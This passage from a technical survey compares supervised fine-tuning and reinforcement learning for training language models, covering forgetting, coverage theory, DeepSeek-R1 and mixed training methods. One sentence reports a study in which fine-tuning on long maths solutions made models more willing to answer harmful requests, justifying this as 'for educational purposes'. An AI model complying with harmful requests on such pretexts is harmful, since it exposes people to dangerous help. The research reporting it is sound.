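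Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. RL rewards A and B equally, so it might cut C to 0.01 and keep A three times as likely as B. The divergence from the starting model is then about 0.43. If every demonstration happens to use B, SFT might end with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, a divergence of about 2.74. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the second has also lost its preference for A. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, a 2026 theoretical analysis of a simple classifier, similarly shows that correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting if the model also learns their style.

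A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% for the language models. Changes in the model's parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether RL keeps the divergence small by using the model's own outputs or by learning from wrong answers. None of the RL runs had an explicit KL penalty. A version of RL that ignored wrong answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that learned from wrong answers caused about as much as SFT. The difference therefore came from learning on-policy, that is, from the model's own outputs.

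SFT can have the same benefit with suitable labels. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when it used the correct labels calculated to move the model least. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) later tested this rule on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Greater divergence was correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting on another. Each correlation used only six runs, so the results are a reason to be cautious about the rule, but they don't refute it.

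Models trained with RL also forget more when they learn several tasks in turn, though still less than models trained with SFT. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. They compared the average score on each task just after training on it with the average at the end of the sequence. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3% with SFT, and from 59.3% to 48.5% with GRPO, an RL method. On a separate set of general tests, the original model averaged 59.5%, the SFT model 44.9% and the GRPO model 53.1%. Both of GRPO's drops were large, though slightly less than half the size of SFT's.

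Adding the usual KL penalty made new tasks harder to learn and didn't reliably protect old ones across the three model sizes. Luo and colleagues explain that the penalty limits how much the model's outputs change on the current task's prompts, while forgetting comes from changes in its outputs on earlier tasks. These changes are closely related only if the tasks are similar.

RL can even make a model forget how to solve problems from its own training set. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved successful rollouts from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on coding, success on each problem fell below its earlier best by an average of 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The order matters because the policy changes during RL, which changes the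 problems and solutions it learns from. Mixing earlier successes back into RL training reduced the forgetting.

The evidence on retention comes mostly from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody has established whether their rule holds for the largest models. Ordinary ability tests can also miss important losses. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, SFT on long maths solutions improved reasoning but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. The models' reasoning contained justifications for answering, such as that the request was "for educational purposes". Training on the same maths data without the long reasoning did much less harm.

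## Why not use reinforcement learning alone?

RL can only reinforce outputs that the model produces during training. If a model almost never solves a problem, its rollouts contain little worth reinforcing, and it may learn more from a few demonstrations than from thousands of its own attempts. However, some strong pretrained models do well with RL alone, and too much supervised fine-tuning can make later RL less effective.

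### How often a group contains a success

If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $n$ rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With eight rollouts per problem, the numbers are:

| Success rate per rollout | Groups with at least one success | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
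| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 57.0% |

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, so only the groups in the last column are useful. At a success rate of 0.1%, about one group in 125 is useful. If a round of SFT raised the rate to 10%, the same amount of sampling would produce about 71 times as many useful groups.

A single success in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each failure, so the update strongly reinforces it and makes it more likely to appear in later groups. Getting the first successes is the hard part. Larger groups help, but at a success rate of 0.1%, a group would need 693 rollouts for an even chance of containing at least one success.

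A reward with partial credit can distinguish between failed attempts, but the differences may not mean much. Suppose four poor answers score 0.66, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.67. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the last answer has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer among three wrong ones. If the extra 0.01 is an accident of scoring, the model learns from noise. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) suggests that something like this happened to a Llama model trained without SFT, because its attempts were uniformly poor.

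### The theory of coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how much the starting model matters. They measure its coverage of good outputs with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and $\sup$ means the largest value over all prompts and outputs. If the best policy gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.0005, the coefficient is at least 1,000. A low coefficient means good coverage. Roughly, it is the number of samples needed to find a good output by chance.

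The analysis assumes that the learner finds out about outputs only by sampling them. It also assumes that every policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle / \beta}$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the output, $\theta$ contains one adjustable weight for each, and $\langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle$ is their weighted sum. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. The best policy must also have this form.

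Foster and colleagues count the samples a learner draws separately from the rewards it requests, since a reward may require a person's time or a slow test. They prove that on some problems, with rewards scaled to a maximum of 1 and $d$ at least $1/\beta^3$, any learner needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{ C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)} \right\}$$

The only way to avoid this is to request rewards for at least an eighth as many outputs as are possible, which is infeasible for text. The exponential term appears because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. This term is about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but about 5 × 10²¹ when $\beta$ is 0.01, so with a weak penalty, how much work is needed usually depends on the coverage.

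The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. Any training algorithm must find that response either by sampling from the starting model, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples, or by trying different weights $\theta$ until one happens to favour it, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with $d$.

Clever algorithms can still save on rewards. Online DPO, which samples from the current policy and hopes for the best, can need about $C_{\text{cov}}$ rewards as well as that many samples. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, works in two phases:

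1. Draw many pairs of outputs from the starting model, and request rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a way that the earlier pairs hardly cover.
2. Fit a reward model to the results, use it to select promising samples from the starting model, request their rewards, and repeat.

The number of rewards grows with $d^2$ and doesn't depend on coverage. The number of samples grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$, in line with the lower bound. A practical drawback is that producing one answer can take about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples even after training, because the finished policy also filters the starting model's samples.

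The lower bound describes the worst case, and in many real problems the learner has more to go on than a single hidden response. Suppose an answer requires ten choices in a row, and the starting model makes each one correctly half the time. If the best policy always answers correctly, the coefficient is 1,024 for the whole answer but only 2 for each choice. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about how the best policy generates text, a learner can take advantage of the smaller coefficient by exploring step by step.

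Demonstrations fall outside the sampling framework because they show the learner an output it didn't have to find. If SFT raises the probability of the good answer from 0.0005 to 0.05, that answer's ratio falls from 1,000 to 10. The theory therefore supports SFT mainly when the initial coverage is poor.

### What happened when DeepSeek skipped SFT

DeepSeek tested RL without SFT on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The developers suspected that human demonstrations would limit the model, because people often leave out steps such as checking their work or reconsidering an approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

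During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer solutions, check them and try alternatives, although no fine-tuning example had demonstrated this.

This success is consistent with the theory, because the starting model already had fairly good coverage. If it had solved every training question 15.6% of the time, 93% of its groups of 16 attempts would have contained at least one correct answer. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero had no separate SFT stage, it had already seen many worked solutions. The run also took a lot of computation, with more than five million rollouts over 10,400 training steps of 512 each.

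R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward didn't penalize this, since a correct answer in the right format scored the same in any mixture of languages. R1-Zero was also weaker at writing and at general questions, which its training hadn't covered.

DeepSeek then built DeepSeek-R1 from the same pretrained model. It started with a cold start, a short round of SFT that prepares a model for RL, using thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero's own outputs, which human annotators had corrected. A first round of RL followed, then more SFT on a broad mixture of tasks and a second round of RL. The scores at each stage were:

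| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
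| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold start raised the AIME score from the original 15.6 to 59.0, before any RL on the new model. But R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on GPQA-Diamond or CNMO, a Chinese maths olympiad. R1's lead of 1.9 points on AIME is small for a competition with only 30 problems. Its clear advantages are in code, following instructions and chat.

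So the case for SFT here rests more on usefulness than on reasoning ability. Even the gain in usefulness can't be clearly credited to SFT alone, because R1 also had more training, different data and additional rewards. One of these rewarded the share of words in the intended language, which reduced language mixing but slightly lowered performance. A better reward can therefore provide some of the benefits of a cold start.

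DeepSeek had no reward it could trust over long training runs for writing and similar tasks, so it used supervised data for them. It used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second RL round. The lack of a reliable reward is a separate reason for SFT, and it applies even when a model has excellent coverage.

### How much supervised training is enough

If a cold start is meant to make success common enough for RL to work, the right amount should depend on what the model can already do. Three studies from 2026 broadly fit this idea, though none tests it directly.

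*SPEAR* (Li, Ji et al., 2026) divided the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset between SFT and RL. It first trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on a stronger model's solutions, then with RL on the remaining problems. Results were best when 30% of the data went to SFT, and gradually worsened as that share grew. The paper suggests that more SFT made the model's exploration during RL less diverse.

But each problem used for SFT was one fewer for RL. At 30%, RL had 5,250 problems, while at 80% it would have had 1,500, so the decline could be due to the smaller number of RL problems. The model also solved 67.4% of the test problems before any training, so it probably didn't need SFT to find its first correct answers. SFT may have helped mainly with format, because the reward was zero for any answer that lacked the required structure.

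A search agent needed SFT to keep RL training stable. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes an agent that looks up information, records facts and then answers a question, writing each action in JSON, a strict data format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a similar final score with or without a cold start (SFT before RL). But without one, the model sometimes collapsed during RL and produced garbled actions that the software couldn't execute. The researchers never saw this after a cold start.

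Rombach and colleagues compared two models on a more unusual task, turning written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with RL, either directly or after SFT on 1,552 examples. They conclude that SFT was indispensable for Llama and largely redundant for Qwen. The table gives the average score for following the rules of the diagram language, with the number of valid diagrams out of 105 in brackets:

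| Model and reward | With SFT | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) |
| Llama, equal weights, separate code | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) |
| Llama, more weight on meaning | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) |
| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 (101) | 0.875 (94) |

The first row supports their conclusion about Llama, but the third goes against it, because Llama did much better without SFT when there was more weight on how well the diagram captured the description. The first two rows use mathematically identical rewards, yet their results without SFT were very different. Rombach and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so some of the apparent need for SFT may be due to chance.

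The result for Qwen is more consistent. Without SFT, its diagrams matched the meaning of the descriptions better under five of the six rewards, but it produced fewer valid diagrams under five of the six. Under equal weights, the score for meaning was 0.601 without SFT and 0.567 with it. Rombach and colleagues think Qwen could already handle the format, and that SFT tied it to the patterns in the training examples.

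Other evidence fits the idea that the need for SFT depends on the starting model. Chu and colleagues' card-game runs failed without it. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models benefit more from RL if they already tend to check their work, backtrack and set intermediate goals. A cold start can teach both these habits and a format.

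### A high SFT score can mislead

Developers often start RL from the SFT model with the highest test score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. They measured the average score on seven maths tests before and after RL.

For Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL, a correlation of about 0.66. Models that scored higher after SFT tended to score higher after RL, but the unexplained variation was large enough to make the highest SFT score a poor guide to the best starting point for RL.

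Repetition was one reason a higher SFT score did not always lead to a better result after RL. Eight passes through the same demonstrations took four times the compute of two and gave a higher SFT score, but a noticeably worse result after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score kept improving for up to four passes, while its post-RL score stopped improving after two. Qwen3-4B-Base did worse after RL the longer SFT continued, even though SFT alone had greatly improved its score.

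The choice of demonstrations had a similar effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly, probably because these were closest to what the model already wrote. But after RL, models trained on the shortest solutions scored well below models trained on a random selection.

Using demonstrations as sparingly as possible is not necessarily best. With the same SFT budget, two passes through half of a large set usually gave better results, both before and after RL, than one pass through all of it. Mistral's final score also rose when it had more examples to learn from.

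### Why too much SFT narrows later exploration

SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated solutions, which lowers the probability of all others. Suppose a model uses method A 70% of the time and method B 30% of the time, and a difficult problem can only be solved with B. If RL samples rollouts in groups of eight, about 94% of groups will include at least one attempt with B. If every demonstration uses A, repeated SFT might reduce B's share to 0.1%. Only about 0.8% of groups would then include B, so RL could rarely reinforce it.

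The model's test score could still rise after SFT even if the model has become a worse starting point for RL, because A may work on most problems and the model now uses it more reliably.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, tried to prevent this by varying the demonstrations. Their method, EquivAug, rewrites a solution using rules such as $a(b+c) = ab+ac$, checks the result with a program, and turns it back into words. They compared it with SFT on the original solutions and on paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the same steps. For Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school maths, the accuracies were:

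| SFT data | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 63.6% | 83.0% |
| Paraphrases | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| EquivAug | 73.4% | 83.1% |

RL erased a gap of nearly 12 points in accuracy between SFT on the original solutions and SFT on the paraphrases, which is good evidence that SFT accuracy can be a poor predictor of accuracy after RL. The evidence that varied solutions help is weaker. EquivAug had the highest accuracy after RL for all three models on both of the study's datasets, but on grade-school maths it led the next-best method by only about 0.1 points for two of the models and 1.2 for the third.

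Liu and colleagues also report a strong rank correlation between the variety of a model's reasoning after SFT and its accuracy after RL (0.87 for maths and 0.67 for logic), but each ranking covers only four training methods. On the logic problems, Qwen2.5-3B had almost no measured variety after SFT on bare answers but still reached the second-highest accuracy after RL. Adding more solutions didn't always help either, since the smallest model did best with up to five per problem and worse with up to 20.

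RL can't always undo excessive SFT. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which RL partly restored abilities that SFT had damaged, but couldn't fully restore them once the model had badly overfitted. The number of passes over the demonstrations may therefore matter as much as the number of demonstrations.

Kang and colleagues found two measurements that predict the result of RL better than the SFT score does. One is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which rises when a model overfits. In their experiments, a rising loss predicted smaller gains from RL, although in the InstructGPT project people preferred models that had trained well past the point where the loss began to rise. The other is pass@k with a large $k$, which can detect correct methods that the model rarely uses. In the example above, if the model used method B only 1% of the time, the method would hardly affect pass@1 but would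 still contribute to pass@256.

With these measurements, the share of variation explained rose by up to 0.5. The measurements also take much less compute than a full RL run, so a developer can compare several SFT models before choosing one. Kang and colleagues suggest first ruling out any model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.

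## How are the two methods combined?

Developers usually run SFT first and RL second. Researchers have also tried using both at once, by adding a supervised term to the RL objective, by giving the model part of a demonstration to complete, or by switching to demonstrations when the model's own attempts fail. A 2026 study found that software bugs had weakened the SFT baselines in comparisons that favoured several of these mixtures over separate stages on maths problems.

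### Separate stages

When the stages are separate, only the model's parameters pass from one to the next. Rufus-Air, which Chang and colleagues described in September 2026, has one SFT stage followed by seven RL stages. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public pretrained model.

The SFT stage used 9 million examples from 17 public datasets and ran on 512 GPUs for about 13 days, which made it the largest expense the team could account for. Scores on held-out tests stopped improving during the first of three passes through the data, so the team began RL from a version saved partway through the second. Before any RL, this version beat the official GLM-4.5-Air model, which had been through RL, on two years of AIME problems, but scored 5.7 points lower on GPQA-Diamond.

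Each RL stage then worked on a different skill:

| RL stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checkers | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Test suites | LiveCodeBench (code) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | Programs and a judge model | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Checks on a database's final state | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
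| Coding agent | Test suites | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | A judge model with the correct answer | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Human preferences | A reward model | Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The team put much of its work into choosing problems. It sampled answers from the current model and dropped problems the model nearly always solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. For the search agent, the model solved 31.4% of the candidate questions in all eight attempts and 15.5% in none, so almost half would have provided no learning signal for GRPO.

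The main weakness of this design is that every stage changes the same parameters, so a later stage can undo the gains of an earlier one. The gain on SWE-bench Verified had disappeared by the end of the pipeline, when the score was back to 65.6. Chang and colleagues say that their order of stages worked but that they have not shown it to be the best. Rufus-Air beat the official model on all but one of the reported tests, though the two differ in data and computation as well as in the order of training.

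There is better evidence for putting SFT before RL. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared both orders with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On five maths tests, adding RL after SFT raised the average score from 47.3 to 52.5, while adding SFT after RL lowered it from 49.4 to 37.4. This order also fits the findings of *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents trained in several stages, where SFT taught the agents valid formats and actions and RL produced most of the gains in ability.

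### A supervised term during RL

InstructGPT included an early mixture of the two methods. When Ouyang and colleagues trained it with RL alone, it got worse at some public language tests, including question answering and translation from French. They therefore added a supervised term to the RL objective $J(\theta)$ and called the result PPO-ptx:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

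Here $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. Each update raises the reward and makes ordinary text more probable. Adding the term reduced the losses more effectively than a stronger KL penalty, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. The term protects old skills and isn't meant to teach new ones, because the passages are not demonstrations of the task.

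Adding demonstrations in the same way can make results worse. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The average score on six maths tests was 45.5 after RL alone and 44.1 after SFT alone, but 40.1 after RL with an ordinary SFT loss added.

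They suspect that the demonstrations overwhelm the rollouts. If the model gives a token a probability of $p$, the update to that token's underlying score is proportional to $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.01 gets an update about ten times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. Rollouts consist mostly of tokens to which the model gives a high probability, but the demonstrations come from another model and contain many to which it gives a low one.

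A supervised term can still work if it fades during RL. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) compared several designs for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. One design began RL from an SFT model. Two others began from a model with only a little training on demonstrations and added a supervised term during RL, either an SFT loss on the demonstrations or a penalty for differing from a frozen SFT model. This term kept its full weight for 100,000 steps, then faded to zero by step 300,000.

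| Training | RL steps | Success in familiar scenes | Success in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 82% | 62% |
| RL only | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| RL from the SFT model | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| RL with a loss on demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| RL with a penalty towards the SFT model | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| RL only | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

RL from the SFT model started ahead but improved slowly, and the guided runs overtook it. It did worst when the required actions changed, succeeding 51% of the time, compared with 79% for the run with the penalty. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that a model fitted closely to demonstrations is harder for RL to change.

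The million-step runs used equal amounts of RL but not equal total computation, because the SFT model also had to be trained and queried. Each result comes from only one or two training runs. Lowering the penalty's weight from 0.6 to 0.1 reduced success to 68% in familiar scenes and 52% in changed ones, which is worse than RL with no guide. None of the runs combined an SFT start with a guide, although this combination is usual for language models trained with a KL penalty.

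### SFT as a special case of RL

Adding the two losses together is less arbitrary than it may look, because one can write the SFT update as an RL update. Jiang and colleagues give the derivation, which for one demonstration $y^*$ comes to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

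The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$ equals 1 if the rollout matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The model produces the demonstration with probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, and dividing by that probability cancels it out. SFT is therefore RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for any other answer. The reward is 25 if the demonstration has a probability of 0.04, and a million if the probability is one in a million.

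In this view of SFT, a correct paraphrase gets no reward, and the least likely demonstrations get the largest rewards. One proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability to offset the division by probability. But DFT makes the model learn less from unlikely tokens, which may be the ones that contain something new.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that training with both losses ultimately reduces to RL. The two updates do have the same algebraic form, but the methods can still learn very different things. The formula leaves out how the model gets its data. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a demonstration, RL would need about a million rollouts to find it, while SFT can use it immediately. The reward implied by SFT also changes whenever the model does, and it contains no information about the quality of other answers,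 whereas a verifier can score an answer that nobody has written before.

### Mixing both signals in one stage

SRFT, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, trains on demonstrations and rollouts at every step. Its loss has four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right] + L_{\text{demo}} + \tfrac{1}{10}e^{H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

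The first term is the SFT loss on a demonstration $y^*$. The last two terms make correct rollouts $y^+$ more probable and wrong rollouts $y^-$ less probable. $L_{\text{demo}}$ is an RL loss that treats the demonstration as another rollout in the group, an idea from the earlier method LUFFY. If eight rollouts all fail, the model normally learns nothing from GRPO, but adding one correct demonstration gives it an advantage of +2.83 and each failure an advantage of −0.35.

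$H$ is the policy's entropy, measured here with natural logarithms. As entropy rises from 0.2 to 1, the weight on imitating demonstrations falls from 0.41 to 0.18, and the weight on the model's own correct answers rises from 0.12 to 0.27. An uncertain model therefore imitates less, which is meant to limit the disruption from unfamiliar text. A model whose answers vary little puts less weight on its own correct answers, because reinforcing them would reduce that variety further.

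SRFT averaged about 59 on five maths tests, compared with 54.5 for SFT followed by RL and 49.3 for RL alone. When Fu and colleagues fixed the SFT weight at 1, the average dropped by 4.0 points, and when they fixed the weight on correct rollouts at 1, it dropped by 2.9. They attribute these drops to removing the link between the weights and entropy. But the SFT weight in SRFT can never exceed 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubles it, and a smaller constant might have worked just as well as the entropy-based weight.

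Prefix-RFT, which Huang and colleagues developed, lets the model finish a demonstration that someone else began. For each problem, it works as follows:

1. Sample seven ordinary rollouts.
2. Cut off a demonstration partway through, and have the model complete it.
3. Score all eight solutions and calculate their advantages as usual.
4. Update the model on all of them, but within the borrowed beginning, use only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain.

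At the start of training, the model receives about the first 95% of a demonstration and completes the rest. Later, the share it receives varies at random between 5% and 95%. If this beginning leads to a better answer than the model finds alone, the completed solution has a high advantage and the model learns the beginning too. Once the model succeeds as often without help, the advantage shrinks and the demonstration influences the model less.

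With the same model and data as in the failed attempt to add an SFT loss, Prefix-RFT averaged 50.8 on the six maths tests, compared with 48.2 for SFT followed by RL. It also needed few demonstrations. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with the full set of demonstrations and 37.6 with about 450, while RL alone scored 30.0.

The limit on borrowed tokens mattered. When Huang and colleagues used 80% of them, the model quickly copied the length of the demonstrations instead of getting better at the problems. Prefix-RFT also remained behind SFT on 256 training problems that an earlier RL run had struggled to solve. The SFT model found a correct answer within 16 attempts on 85% of these problems, and the RL model did so on 14%. The gap is partly a result of the team choosing problems on which RL did badly.

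### Switching to demonstrations when RL fails

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, use demonstrations only for problems the model can't yet solve. In an initial test, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with RL. RL did better on problems the original model solved in at least three of eight attempts, while SFT did better on those it never solved. SFT also made the model fail some problems it could previously solve.

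ReLIFT runs RL as usual, but if all eight rollouts for a problem fail, it adds a correct solution from a stronger model or a person to a buffer. When the buffer holds a full batch, the model takes one SFT step on it and returns to RL. SFT steps are therefore frequent early in training and become rarer as the model improves.

ReLIFT averaged 51.1 on six tests, compared with 45.5 for RL and 48.9 for SFT, and used 13% of the demonstrations. Its answers averaged about 1,100 tokens, while the SFT model's averaged about 10,000. Ma and colleagues used the same problems for all three methods and the same number of steps for RL and ReLIFT. But their main comparison doesn't include SFT followed by RL, the obvious alternative.

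The rule for choosing problems is also imprecise. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail about 66% of the time. The buffer may therefore contain many problems that the model could have learned to solve through RL with more attempts.

### The comparison after two bug fixes

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these comparisons had used poorly trained SFT models. The main cause was a bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training library. To save memory, training software often processes a batch in several parts and adds up the resulting updates. With one common setting, DeepSpeed silently dropped every part but the first.

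A second bug, in other training software, gave too much weight to tokens from parts of the batch that contained less text. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with. Another problem was that SRFT's baseline used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the other studies.

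Limozin and colleagues then compared the methods on six maths tests and three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths | Other subjects | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | Three new runs |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | Three new runs |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | New runs |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | Published |
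| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | Published |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | One new run |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | One new run |

SRFT's maths score is lower here than in its paper because this average includes AIME 2025, a harder test. Prefix-RFT's published score also differs slightly from the one above.

All the methods compared used the same starting model, the same 46,000 problems and demonstrations, and eight rollouts per problem. They weren't matched for computation, because every mixed method trained for 500 steps, while the full SFT-then-RL run had 500 RL steps plus the SFT stage. But the 50-step run still had a higher maths score than any mixed method, with about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

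The difference was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at maths. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 on five tests, while the best mixed method averaged 21.5. Llama's training reward was about 60% when RL began after SFT, but with LUFFY and ReLIFT it started near zero and never passed 30%. This fits the argument about coverage, because the mixed methods used much of their computation on rollouts from which the model could learn little. Some of the published Llama scores used a different prompt format, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

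These results are strong evidence that the reported advantage of the mixtures on maths came from weak baselines. Mixing may still be useful, since SRFT had the best score outside maths and a mixed stage might help a model that has already had proper SFT. The conclusion may also not apply to other kinds of model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on vision-language models in which SFT followed by RL, and several other combinations, could do worse than RL alone.

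### Imitating the model's own successes

A model can generate its own demonstrations for SFT. In expert iteration, the model attempts each problem several times, a verifier removes the wrong answers, and SFT trains the model on the rest. The improved model then generates the next set of answers. The name comes from a 2017 program for the board game Hex, in which a network learned to imitate the moves found by a slower search that the network itself guided.

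Expert iteration is close to RL. Fu and colleagues show that if correct answers earn +1 and wrong answers −1, the RL loss splits into a part that imitates correct rollouts and a part that makes wrong ones less probable. Expert iteration keeps only the first part. It is easier to run than RL because sampling and training can happen separately and developers can inspect the data in between.

Its weakness is that the model learns most from problems it can already solve. With eight attempts per problem, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies an average of 7.2 solutions, while one it solves 10% of the time supplies 0.8. Keeping at most one solution per problem reduces this imbalance, but a problem the model never solves still supplies nothing.

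Developers can also feed the results of RL back into SFT. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful rollouts from preliminary RL runs to the SFT data for a new model, which was then also trained with RL. Hou and colleagues' maths experiments suggest that this can preserve most of the benefit of RL.

### A teacher's score for every token

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns by SFT on a stronger teacher's outputs. On-policy distillation has the student write the output and the teacher score it. For each token $y_t$ that the student writes, the usual score is

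$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

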